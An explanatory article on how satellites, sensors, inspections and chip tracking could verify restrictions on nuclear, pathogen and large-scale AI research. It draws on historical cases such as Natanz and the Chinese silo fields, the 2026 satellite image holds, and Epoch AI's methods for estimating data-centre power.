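# Global monitoring technologies and the enforcement of restrictions on dangerous research

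## What monitoring must achieve for a research restriction to hold

Global monitoring technologies observe activity across large parts of the world. They include imaging satellites, networks of seismic and chemical sensors, computer chips that can report on their own use, and programs that probe every public address on the internet. They are relevant to an old problem in arms control. A government may promise to give up a line of dangerous research, or forbid its citizens to pursue it, but the ban means little if nobody can tell whether the work has stopped.

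This section uses three kinds of research as cases: building nuclear weapons, experimenting on dangerous pathogens and training very capable AI systems. A nuclear weapon takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the reactors or enrichment plants that produce it, and a staff of engineers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one explosive device: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. Pathogen experiments need samples or genetic material, a laboratory with protective equipment and a few trained biologists, and ordinary medical research uses most of the same equipment. Training a very capable AI system takes buildings, electricity and, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp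 and colleagues, 2025), thousands of specialised chips running for months.

No monitoring system catches every violation, but it does not need to. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes that monitoring should have a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for others to act. A significant violation may involve dozens of missiles, whereas a single laboratory may be enough if it works with a pathogen that spreads by itself.

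### Traces, sensors and error rates

Monitors can only find an activity that leaves a measurable trace, or *signature*, such as heat, the shape of a building, a gas, a tremor or a reply from a server. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloth, and laboratories then analyse single particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across. The isotopes in these particles can reveal what material people handled there, even in the past. Large computing sites give off heat, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes as a promising signature for infrared cameras. A small biology laboratory gives off little that is measurable from outside.

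*Coverage* is the share of relevant places, devices or people that a system observes at all. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of how states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the company that owns them, a coverage of 78%. It estimates that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

*Resolution* is the smallest detail that a sensor can distinguish. For satellite images, it is the width of ground in one pixel. A twelve-metre lorry is just over one pixel long at ten metres per pixel and 24 pixels long at half a metre per pixel. *Revisit time* is the interval between two observations of the same place. If a satellite returns every five days and a convoy stays for one day, the satellite has a one in five chance of passing over while the convoy is there, and cloud can reduce the chance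 of seeing it.

*Detection probability* is the chance that monitors notice a real violation within a stated time. The IAEA breaks it into two parts, the chance of looking at the right item and the chance of recognising what is wrong with it. For the first part its inspectors use a formula for the number of items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in store, β is the chance of a miss that the inspectors accept, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, a thief would have to empty four to get a significant quantity. To have a 20% chance of picking at least one empty container, inspectors must check 6; for 50% they must check 16, and for 90% they must check 44. Raising the chance from 20% to 90% therefore requires about seven times as many checks. The formula assumes that the inspectors'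 instrument never errs. If they have a 90% chance of picking the one container that someone has tampered with, and their instrument recognises the tampering half the time, they have a 45% chance of detecting it.

The *false alarm rate* is the chance that monitors flag an innocent site, device or person. Lowering it also lowers the chance of detecting a real violation. An inspector who compares a plant's books with its measured stock, and raises an alarm at any gap larger than two standard deviations of the measurement error, will flag an honest plant about 4.5% of the time. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts this to 0.3%, but the inspector will then mistake more real losses for measurement error. The IAEA generally sets the false alarm rate at a small value such as 1%, which is tolerable when checking a list of known plants but unworkable when monitoring a whole population.

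A *chokepoint* is a material, machine or service that an activity needs and few suppliers provide. Chokepoints help because monitors can watch the few suppliers instead of the many possible users. Advanced AI chips, for example, can be counted only because a handful of companies design and make them. Biology has fewer chokepoints, since thousands of firms sell the common equipment.

### Watching with and without consent

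*Verification* checks whether a party keeps a stated commitment, by means that the parties have agreed or accepted. *Surveillance* is the systematic observation of people, places or devices, with or without their agreement. A camera that a state lets the IAEA install in a plutonium store serves verification, while a camera network that follows every car in a city is surveillance. A single satellite can do both. As UNIDIR points out, nobody can legally verify a state's compliance with a treaty it never joined, though other states can still watch that state.

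Monitoring methods also differ in whether they require access. *National technical means* is the treaty term for monitoring that a state does on its own, without entering the other state's territory. It includes spy satellites, high-flying aircraft and instruments that detect radioactive particles after a nuclear test. UNIDIR adds that the phrase has long also served as a euphemism for all kinds of intelligence, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. On-site inspectors, seals on valves and reporting functions built into chips, by contrast, require consent from the state or the manufacturer.

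Wasil and colleagues sort ten ways of checking an AI agreement along these lines. They count five as national technical means (remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence), three as inspections that need access, and two as functions that depend on chip design. These categories are less distinct than they look, because customs records are often held by a third country that has to share them, and a whistleblower is by definition an insider.

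Access lets a monitor see what a site is for. An analyst can locate a data centre from outside, but Baker and colleagues warn that this falls far short of showing how its owner uses the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspection could often substitute for technical tools that do not yet exist. States are reluctant to grant access because, as the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue, monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to endanger the state that allows it.

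Nuclear arms control began with remote monitoring and added on-site inspections later. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before the test ban of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many on-site inspections to allow. They therefore banned only the tests that each could detect from afar, those in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and left underground testing legal. Both countries also relied on remote monitoring alone ("national technical means") to verify the missile limits of the 1970s. Inspectors first entered missile bases under the 1987 INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles. That treaty collapsed in 2019, and by April 2026 the last agreement limiting American and Russian arsenals had expired with no successor. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with McKeon, 2026) concludes that politics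 has held back nuclear verification more than technology has.

### From collection to response

Monitoring leads to enforcement only if five steps all succeed. Someone has to collect data on the right place, notice something unusual in the data, identify it as the forbidden activity, attribute it to a responsible party, and respond before the violator has what it wanted. Each step depends on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each step works 80% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

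Iraq's secret nuclear programme, which came to light in 1991, escaped monitoring at the collection stage. According to Mayhew and colleagues, safeguards had until then concentrated in practice on the material and plants that states declared. Even careful measurements at those sites could not detect work elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA responded with a model agreement that gave its inspectors more information and a right to visit more locations.

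A monitor can also receive evidence of a violation and be unable to distinguish it from measurement error. Plants that handle nuclear material as powder or liquid always find some difference between their recorded and measured stock, because every measurement has some error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, the error can reach 40 kilograms. That is five times the 8 kilograms that the IAEA defines as a significant quantity, so a loss of 8 kilograms would be indistinguishable from the error. The IAEA accepts that its accounting has a low probability of detecting such a loss where stocks or flows are very large, which is one reason it adds cameras and seals.

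After the attacks on its embassies in Africa, the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, recalls that Washington could not persuade critics that it had correctly identified the plant as connected to weapons. Such identification is especially hard in biology because the rules permit defensive work on pathogens but forbid offensive work, and Roberts judges the line between them murky. Even a monitor with a perfect view of an experiment might not be able to tell whether it was defensive or offensive.

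Attribution has to convince the governments that would bear the burden of acting on it. In the "Yellow Rain" affair, the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It won little support, and many allies concluded they could not trust American evidence. Roberts suspects that some of them also found it more convenient to argue about the evidence than to join in punishing the accused.

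A restriction also depends on how states respond to violations. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Ikle (1960) pointed out that the risk of detection does not deter a violator who expects to gain more than it loses by being caught. Roberts gives a later example, in which Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance because its violations hardly threatened them. The IAEA reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, and states decide what to do.

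A response can also come too late. The IAEA estimates that a state with all its preparations complete could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, but the 2001 edition of its glossary set a goal of detecting the sudden loss of such material within one month. Transport and final assembly take extra time, but that may not make up the difference. A week's delay matters less when an AI training run lasts months, because an inspector can still stop it before most of it is done. With pathogens, the danger includes accidents, which can happen on the first day of an experiment.

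### Combining methods

Mayhew and colleagues deny that any single technique is a "golden key", and designers of verification systems accordingly stack several. If the methods work independently, a violator escapes only when every one of them misses. The combined detection probability is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the detection probabilities of the separate methods. Four methods that each detect with a probability of 30% each miss with a probability of 70%. All four miss with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%, so together they detect about 76% of violations. A fifth would bring the figure to 83%. False alarms accumulate by the same arithmetic: four methods with a 1% false alarm rate give an innocent site a chance of almost 4% of setting off at least one.

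This calculation depends heavily on the methods being independent. Suppose that all four look for heat, and that half of all violators run sites with no unusual heat. Every method misses those sites. If each method catches the other violators 60% of the time, its average is still 30%, but the four together catch only 49%, and adding more heat sensors cannot raise that above 50%. A new method therefore adds most when it fails for a different reason from the existing ones. Shared errors cause the same problem on a smaller scale in measurement, where, as the IAEA explains, repetition averages out random error but not a systematic error common to every repetition.

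Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers for monitoring AI: security features on the chip, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. However, whistleblowing and interviews both depend on people who know of the violation, so a state can weaken both by confining the secret to a few loyal employees. The six layers therefore probably perform like a smaller number of truly independent ones, though nobody has measured how many.

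A violator can also choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden training runs in declared data centres but only 20% of those in secret ones, a rational violator would build a secret one and face a 20% chance of detection. Spending money to raise the 90% to 95% would therefore achieve almost nothing. Baker and colleagues give the general rule that a system is as strong as its weakest route, except against violators who spread small breaches over several routes.

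### Places, events, devices and people

Which of these quantities is hardest to improve depends on what the monitor observes. An enrichment plant or a large data centre stays in one place for years, so a long revisit time does little harm and evidence builds up from one image to the next. The main worry is coverage, since there may be sites that nobody thought to look at.

An explosion or a release of gas lasts seconds or days, so sensors have to run all the time to catch it. The seismic, underwater-sound, low-frequency-sound and radiation stations built for the 1996 nuclear test ban work this way. Such sensors may detect an event well before anyone can say who caused it.

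Chips and servers can be moved, sold and housed by the thousand in one building, but each has a maker and an owner, and engineers can design it to report information about itself. The value of those reports depends on whether the owner can forge them.

People are the hardest to monitor. The knowledge in their heads can't be detected from outside, and there are billions of them, nearly all innocent. Monitors looking for a nuclear weapons programme can search for buildings, shipments and perhaps a test explosion before they need to follow any individual, and those looking for large-scale AI training can search for buildings and chips. A small pathogen laboratory has much less to detect, so anyone who wants to police one from outside soon has to consider watching the people who work there.

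## What satellites can see

An imaging satellite is a telescope that points down, and the width of its main mirror limits the detail it can separate. Light spreads slightly when it passes through any opening, so a single point on the ground becomes a small blurred disc in the picture. If two objects stand so close together that their discs overlap, the picture shows one smudge. A wider mirror makes the discs smaller, and a lower orbit brings the objects further apart as the telescope views them. For a round mirror the limit is

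smallest detail ≈ 1.22 × λ × H ÷ D

where λ is the wavelength of the light, H is the height of the satellite and D is the width of the mirror. Green light has a wavelength of about 0.55 micrometres, or 0.00000055 metres. From 500 kilometres up, through a mirror 1.1 metres wide, the limit is 1.22 × 0.00000055 × 500,000 ÷ 1.1, which comes to about 0.3 metres.

To distinguish details 10 centimetres apart from a height of about 500 kilometres, a satellite would need a mirror 3.4 metres wide, well beyond the Hubble Space Telescope's 2.4 metres. At 250 kilometres, a 1.7-metre mirror would be enough, but the thin air at that height drags on the satellite, which then needs fuel to stay up. The OECD notes that a commercial 10-centimetre sensor went into orbit in March 2025, though a launch does not guarantee pictures of that quality. The best resolution in commercial catalogues is usually about 30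 centimetres. The American company Maxar (now called Vantor) had already reached that by 2019, according to The Next Web's *We've surrounded the Earth with surveillance satellites* (2019).

At 30 centimetres per pixel, a car is about 15 pixels long, and a person seen from above fills one or two. An analyst can tell a lorry from a bus or count the cooling units on a roof, but can't read a number plate or recognise a face. Paint can fool the analyst. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* describes how Russia painted exact outlines of its bombers onto runways.

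### Sharpness, area and revisit time

A high-resolution satellite camera photographs a narrow strip of ground. If its detector is 40,000 pixels across and each pixel covers 0.3 metres, the strip is 12 kilometres wide. A satellite at an altitude of 500 kilometres circles the Earth about 15 times a day, and its daylight passes cross the equator some 2,700 kilometres apart. With a 12-kilometre strip, it would need about 225 days to photograph all the ground between them. Operators can shorten the wait by tilting the satellite sideways, which lets it photograph a chosen place again within days. But they have to choose the place first, and they wouldn't know to choose a secret site.

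Planet Labs, a company in San Francisco, accepted blurrier pictures in order to cover more ground. Most of its satellites are about the size of a loaf of bread, and each pixel in their pictures covers about three metres of ground. If each satellite photographs a strip 27 kilometres across, a hundred of them flying in a line can fill the 2,700-kilometre gap every day. Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that the company has more than two hundred satellites and can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. Litwintschik (2026), in *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*, found only 97 in the company's own list of satellites in orbit, which is still close to the hundred needed.

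Cheaper launches made this affordable. According to The Next Web, launch costs had fallen by 90% since the Space Shuttle era, and Planet had put up 331 satellites in about six years. *Eyes Wide Open*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that entrepreneurs were founding remote-sensing companies about ten times faster around 2015 than a decade earlier.

The two kinds of satellite work best together. A daily image at three metres per pixel can show that someone has cleared a patch of desert but not what they are building there. An analyst who notices the clearing can order a sharper image of that one spot.

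Counts of Earth observation satellites vary with what they include. The OECD cites a US Geological Survey figure of 472 in 2024, of which governments operated 202 and private companies 270. *Proposed cuts to satellite funding are a threat to science* (Guenther and Perez Quinn, 2026) puts the number at nearly 1,500. Two years of launches cannot easily explain the difference, and the higher figure probably includes many small, military or weather satellites that the lower one leaves out.

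A high-resolution image from the European company Airbus costs in the low hundreds of dollars, according to Columbia Journalism Review. At $300 an image, buying one image of each of 100 known sites every week for a year would cost about $1.6 million, which a small government or a large charity could afford. The European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites provide coarser images for free, at ten metres per pixel.

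Searching for unknown sites is harder because someone has to examine the images. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, and one daily image of all of it at three metres per pixel contains about 17 trillion pixels. Software can screen the images first. The Next Web describes a Stanford team that trained a program on aerial photographs of North Carolina and found almost 600 industrial livestock farms that manual mapping had missed. But livestock farms are common and look alike. Suppose a program searches all the world's land each day for a rare type of facility, in squares one kilometre wide. If it wrongly flags one square in 10,000, it will produce about 15,000 false alarms a day, while only a few real sites exist.

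### Radar, heat and radio

Ordinary cameras need daylight and clear sky, and clouds cover about half of the world's land at any moment. A satellite that passes over a site every day may therefore get a usable picture only every other day on average, and in a rainy season it may get none for weeks.

Radar satellites solve both problems because they send out their own microwaves, which pass through cloud, and record the echoes, so they need no sunlight. But microwaves are much longer than light waves. By the formula above, a radar with a typical wavelength of three centimetres would need an antenna 61 kilometres wide to separate details of 0.3 metres from 500 kilometres. Engineers avoid this with a technique called synthetic aperture radar, in which the satellite sends pulses from thousands of points along its path and a computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received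 them. Across the path, sharpness depends on the range of frequencies in each pulse. The smallest separable distance is the speed of light divided by twice that range, so a pulse spanning one gigahertz separates objects 15 centimetres apart along the beam. The OECD reports that an American company released a radar image with 16-centimetre detail in 2023, sharper than the best ordinary photographs on sale.

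Radar is good at finding metal objects and disturbed ground. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, combined radar with other satellite data to look for fishing boats around the disputed Spratly Islands. It found far more boats than were broadcasting their positions, The Next Web reports. Analysts can also compare radar images from two passes over the same place to see where the surface has changed. The investigative group Bellingcat did this with free data from Europe's Sentinel-1 radar satellite to map war damage across Iran and the Gulf in 2026. Radar can show that a building went up overnight in bad weather, but it cannot show what is under a metal roof. Its images also have no colour and take training to read.

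Thermal cameras can show whether a plant is running, by day or night, because they record the infrared light that warm surfaces give off. This light has a longer wavelength than visible light, so the pictures are coarser. At a wavelength of four micrometres, the 1.1-metre mirror in the earlier example could not distinguish details smaller than 2.2 metres. The British company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In January 2026 it published one of a large bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the company, the image shows heat from the chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and so shows which sections were active. SatVu hopes a future fleet will make up to 20 visits a day.

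These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, and one of them goes too far. In SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), the company offers oversight "regardless of weather", but cloud blocks infrared light as it blocks visible light. The Texas image also illustrates a deeper limit. A bitcoin mine and an AI data centre both turn electricity into heat, and the heat does not reveal which calculations produced it. A thermal image is more useful for checking a claim that a plant has shut down, because a cold reactor or an idle cooling system contradicts an owner who says it is working, and a hot one contradicts an owner who says it has stopped. (Analysts also use cooling equipment to estimate how much power a data centre draws.)

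Some satellites carry radio receivers instead of cameras. Several fly in formation, and each records when a signal arrives. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so small differences in arrival time let a computer work out where the transmitter is. The OECD lists ship radars, emergency beacons and even handheld radios among the sources that satellites can pick up if the signal is strong enough, and adds that analysts can sometimes identify the individual transmitter. This helps most with ships, which rely on radar, and with military units, but it helps little with a factory or laboratory that communicates by buried cable. Detecting a transmitter also does not reveal what its owner is doing.

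### What imagery found and missed

Satellites have contributed less to nuclear discoveries than one might expect from their technical abilities. In most of the best-known cases, a person pointed to the site or explained its purpose, and satellite images confirmed it.

| Site | Construction began | Purpose became known | Delay | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarmiya, Iraq | about 1987 | mid-1991 | about 4 years | a defector |
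| Natanz, Iran | 2001 | August 2002, in public | under 2 years | an exile group |
| Fordow, Iran | 2006 or earlier | September 2009, in public | 3 years or more | probably a spy |
| Al Kibar, Syria | about 2001 | spring 2007 | about 6 years | intelligence reports, then an image |
| Yumen, China | about March 2020 | June 2021, in public | about 15 months | an image |
| Hami, China | about March 2021 | July 2021, in public | under 5 months | an image |

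American spy satellites photographed Iraq for years before the Gulf War of 1991, but when the bombing started, the American target list contained only two nuclear sites. Inspectors later found more than twenty. Analysts had misunderstood one of them, Tarmiya, where Iraq was installing large electromagnets to enrich uranium. The United States had used this method in the 1940s and later gave it up as inefficient, so few analysts were looking for it. The buildings were plainly visible from above, but nobody connected them with enrichment until an Iraqi defector described the programme in 1991. Satellites then proved useful for tracking the equipment as Iraqi crews moved it, and in June inspectors caught up with a convoy and photographed it.

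Iran started building an enrichment plant at Natanz in 2001. On 14 August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, publicly disclosed the secret site at a press conference in Washington, but wrongly described it as a fuel factory. The Institute for Science and International Security, a small research group in Washington, then bought commercial satellite images and in December identified a probable centrifuge plant, partly from the large halls Iran was building below ground. Iran later covered the halls with earth, after which images would have shown much less. American intelligence agencies may well have known about the site before the exiles spoke, but they have not published when or how they learned of it.

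A satellite image of a tunnel shows an entrance and a heap of rock, which may not reveal the tunnel's purpose, since many countries dig tunnels for storage or military use. Iran built a second enrichment plant in tunnels under a mountain at Fordow. On 21 September 2009, apparently aware that others had found it, Iran told the IAEA about a new plant. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France revealed the site publicly four days later. Western officials said they had been watching it for several years but did not say what had first drawn their attention. Press reports in 2023 credited an Iranian official who spied for Britain with revealing its nuclear purpose.

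Archived satellite images let inspectors check a builder's account of past construction, as they did with Iran. Iran told the IAEA that work on the plant had begun in the second half of 2007, but commercial images obtained by the agency showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Some of that earlier work may have had another purpose.

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, in the desert near the Euphrates, went undetected for longest. According to the account American officials gave in 2008, they received indications in 2005 of a joint Syrian and North Korean project somewhere in the region. They searched images of the area and in 2006 found a building whose purpose they could not determine. It had a plain outer shell and little visible security. In spring 2007 they obtained photographs taken at ground level, some of them inside the building, which showed a reactor like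 North Korea's. Israel bombed it that September, before it had started operating. Syria denied that it was a reactor, but the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

As far as the public record shows, no informant directed researchers to the three Chinese missile fields they found in 2021. In June Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute in California announced that they had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in the western desert. Eveleth had searched Planet's images for the dome-shaped shelters that Chinese crews had put up over silos at a training site. A month later Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported a second field near Hami, and in August a researcher at a US Air Force institute found a third in Inner Mongolia.

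Several things made the silos easier to find than the reactor or the enrichment plants. The researchers knew what a Chinese silo shelter looked like, and the first field had more than a hundred of them, set in a regular grid across some 1,800 square kilometres of empty desert with little cloud. Daily images were also available by then, unlike in 2002 or 2006. The images show the silos but not how many of them hold missiles.

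The political science site Good Authority judges that US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, probably knew about the silos long before outside researchers first reported them publicly. In its view, the command may have kept quiet to protect its sources or to avoid pressure at home for a tougher line on China. In *Commercial satellites — not US intelligence — revealed China's missile program*, the site's contributor Milonopoulos concludes that private organisations, rather than leaders in Beijing and Washington, ended up deciding when the public would learn about the silos.

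All the delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average, because the table can only include sites that somebody eventually found. The sample is also tiny. Still, the two silo fields suggest that daily images have shortened the delay for large projects with a familiar outline. The record contains no similar evidence for a single ordinary-looking building.

### Who can withhold an image

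Outside researchers depend on companies for satellite images, and many of the leading companies are American. Since 1992, as Columbia Journalism Review explains, every commercial operator based in the United States has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence allows the government to order a company to withhold images for reasons of national security, a power called shutter control. Because the order goes to a satellite operator rather than a newspaper, it is largely immune to challenge under the constitutional protection of the press.

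The government has never formally used this power. In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon instead bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite able to photograph the country in high resolution. In 2020, the government revised the rules to narrow its authority and promised that any limit would cover the "smallest area" and last only "for the shortest period necessary". It also acknowledged that foreign satellites could often supply the same data.

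Informal pressure and company policy have since restricted satellite images more than the law has. Planet and Maxar both limited or delayed images of Gaza after the war there began in October 2023. In May 2024 Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit pictures of its territory, which it feared Russia would exploit. Ukraine itself relied on commercial images bought by the American government, and in 2025 the United States temporarily cut off its access to them.

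The restrictions of 2026 went much further. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. On 6 March Planet announced a four-day hold on new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones, and within a week it had extended the hold to fourteen days and added all of Iran. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters on 4 April that Planet would withhold the images indefinitely because the US government had asked every provider to do so. Planet made exceptions case by case. Vantor also restricted access but denied that it was acting on a specific government request (Gohd, *'It probably will start a precedent'*).

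American officials said they feared that Iran would use the pictures to target American forces. Columbia Journalism Review found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and noted that Iran had its own satellite pictures. It quotes Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, who accepted the case for a short delay: "A two-week delay solves the targeting problem." Lair suspected that the indefinite hold had more to do with embarrassment. On the first day of the war, a missile had hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 175 people. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how news organisations used satellite images and video to conclude that the missile was probably American, while President Trump denied it. News organisations later reported that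 a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion.

Other images partly filled the gap. *The Washington Post* counted the damage to American bases by starting from 128 satellite pictures that Iranian state-affiliated media had published. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the newspaper's reporters checked 109 of them against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 and documented 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites. They also used older Planet images to see how the bases had looked before. The count relied on one side in the war choosing to publish images. Sentinel-2's ten-metre pixels can confirm that a large building has gone, but they rarely show what it was or which weapon hit it.

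Reports from the second half of the year are hard to reconcile. In July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images, and in the same week Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) described newly released Planet pictures. But in November, Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that restrictions by Planet and Vantor now covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon. The article included a Planet picture of a Saudi airport dated 18 September, so the block was not total. Planet may have restored only part of its service, or tightened its rules again in the autumn.

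Congress may make the arrangement more formal. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the industry, especially the companies that regularly supply the government. NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), an Israeli report in Russian, cites an objection from Kevin O'Connell, who has headed the US Office of Space Commerce, that China can easily supply its own pictures of the same places. The United States had already sanctioned three Chinese firms in May for providing satellite images to Iran.

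Some governments are buying satellite capacity that they control. Planet Labs announced in *Planet Awarded Landmark German Federal Contract* (2026) that Germany had bought exclusive use of satellite capacity, with the data held on European computers. Turkey owns Göktürk-1, which Kelevitch lists with a resolution of 0.7 metres and a revisit time of about two days over Turkish territory. A government that owns a satellite can still refuse to share its images, so such control protects the buyer more than it protects outside researchers.

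For anyone checking a ban on dangerous research, the length of a hold on images matters more than whether there is one. A two-week hold would have made little difference at Yumen, where construction had been under way for over a year before anyone outside government noticed. An indefinite hold is more serious, and Abdel-Ghani names the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work that the restrictions have hampered. In early March, Vantor had written that its images showed reconstruction at several Iranian nuclear and missile sites. American intelligence agencies could still watch those sites with their own satellites, but other governments and outside researchers had fewer ways to check what Washington said about them.

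## Finding and measuring AI data centres

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and AI chips do so in very little space. A standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 chips on half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, as much as a hundred American homes. A cabinet in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that maps such sites. Blowing air through the cabinets cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid through metal plates mounted on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and machines outside the building release that heat into the air.

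Those machines are usually cooling towers or air-cooled chillers. A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate under a fan that may be several metres wide. An air-cooled chiller is a box with many smaller fans that draw air over refrigerant coils. Both need open air, so they stand on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them.

Large data centres also have rows of backup generators, usually diesel, and a substation that brings in power from the grid. Substations in the United States are typically open grey slabs with boxes and cables on them, while Chinese builders often put a roof over theirs. Hospitals also have backup generators, and factories have substations. But according to Epoch AI, the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

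### From fans to chips

Epoch AI starts its search for data centres with company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers looked through satellite images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it from an Amazon site in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data centre in New Albany, Ohio, and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

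Analysts can use permits to estimate the size of American data centres. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit because its diesel backup generators pollute, and the application lists the number and power of the planned generators. Many owners buy enough backup power to run the whole site, so the generators' total power suggests the site's size. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI data centres now have much less backup power than they would need at full load.

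To estimate the power a site can use today, the researchers count its cooling equipment. They studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the capacity of a unit depends on its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. The calculation then runs:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

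IT power is the electricity that the servers and their network can draw. The cooling overhead is included because the cooling plant removes heat from lights and power supplies as well as from the servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

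One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from these measurements, or about 15 per fan. A permit for the building lists the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry counts three gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts. The permit therefore implies 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts, less than 1% above the estimate from the photograph.

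Another formula converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The two overheads cover everything that draws power alongside the AI chips, such as ordinary processors, memory and network switches. Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74 for many servers. At that factor, a building with 100 megawatts of IT power would hold about 57,000 chips that draw one kilowatt each.

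Because chips differ in speed, researchers convert the count into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. If each of the 57,000 chips is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the building has about 144,000 H100-equivalents. A photograph of the roof does not show which chips are inside, so unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the company was buying about three months before the building opened.

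### How accurate the estimates are

In two cases Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity of a site, and its estimates were almost exact. For other sites, it compared its estimates with indirect figures, such as the power that a known number of chips would need, and the estimates were between 77% and 118% of those figures. This comparison makes the model look more accurate than a test on new data would, because the researchers found larger errors at first and then adjusted the model, partly to fit the same reference data. Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 megawatts, that range is about 71 to 140 megawatts.

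Mistaking one machine for another can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and arrived at an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The researchers noticed the mistake because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size. A mistake that produced a plausible estimate would have been harder to catch. The model also does not work on Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

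Comparing several sources helps in estimating a data centre's power. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which the cloud company Oracle runs for OpenAI, the group has six sources on the power of each building. Their figures range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the group settled on 147.

### Measuring known sites and finding unknown ones

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is estimated from chip sales. The database lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts. Coverage has grown quickly. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that it was 15% in November 2025.

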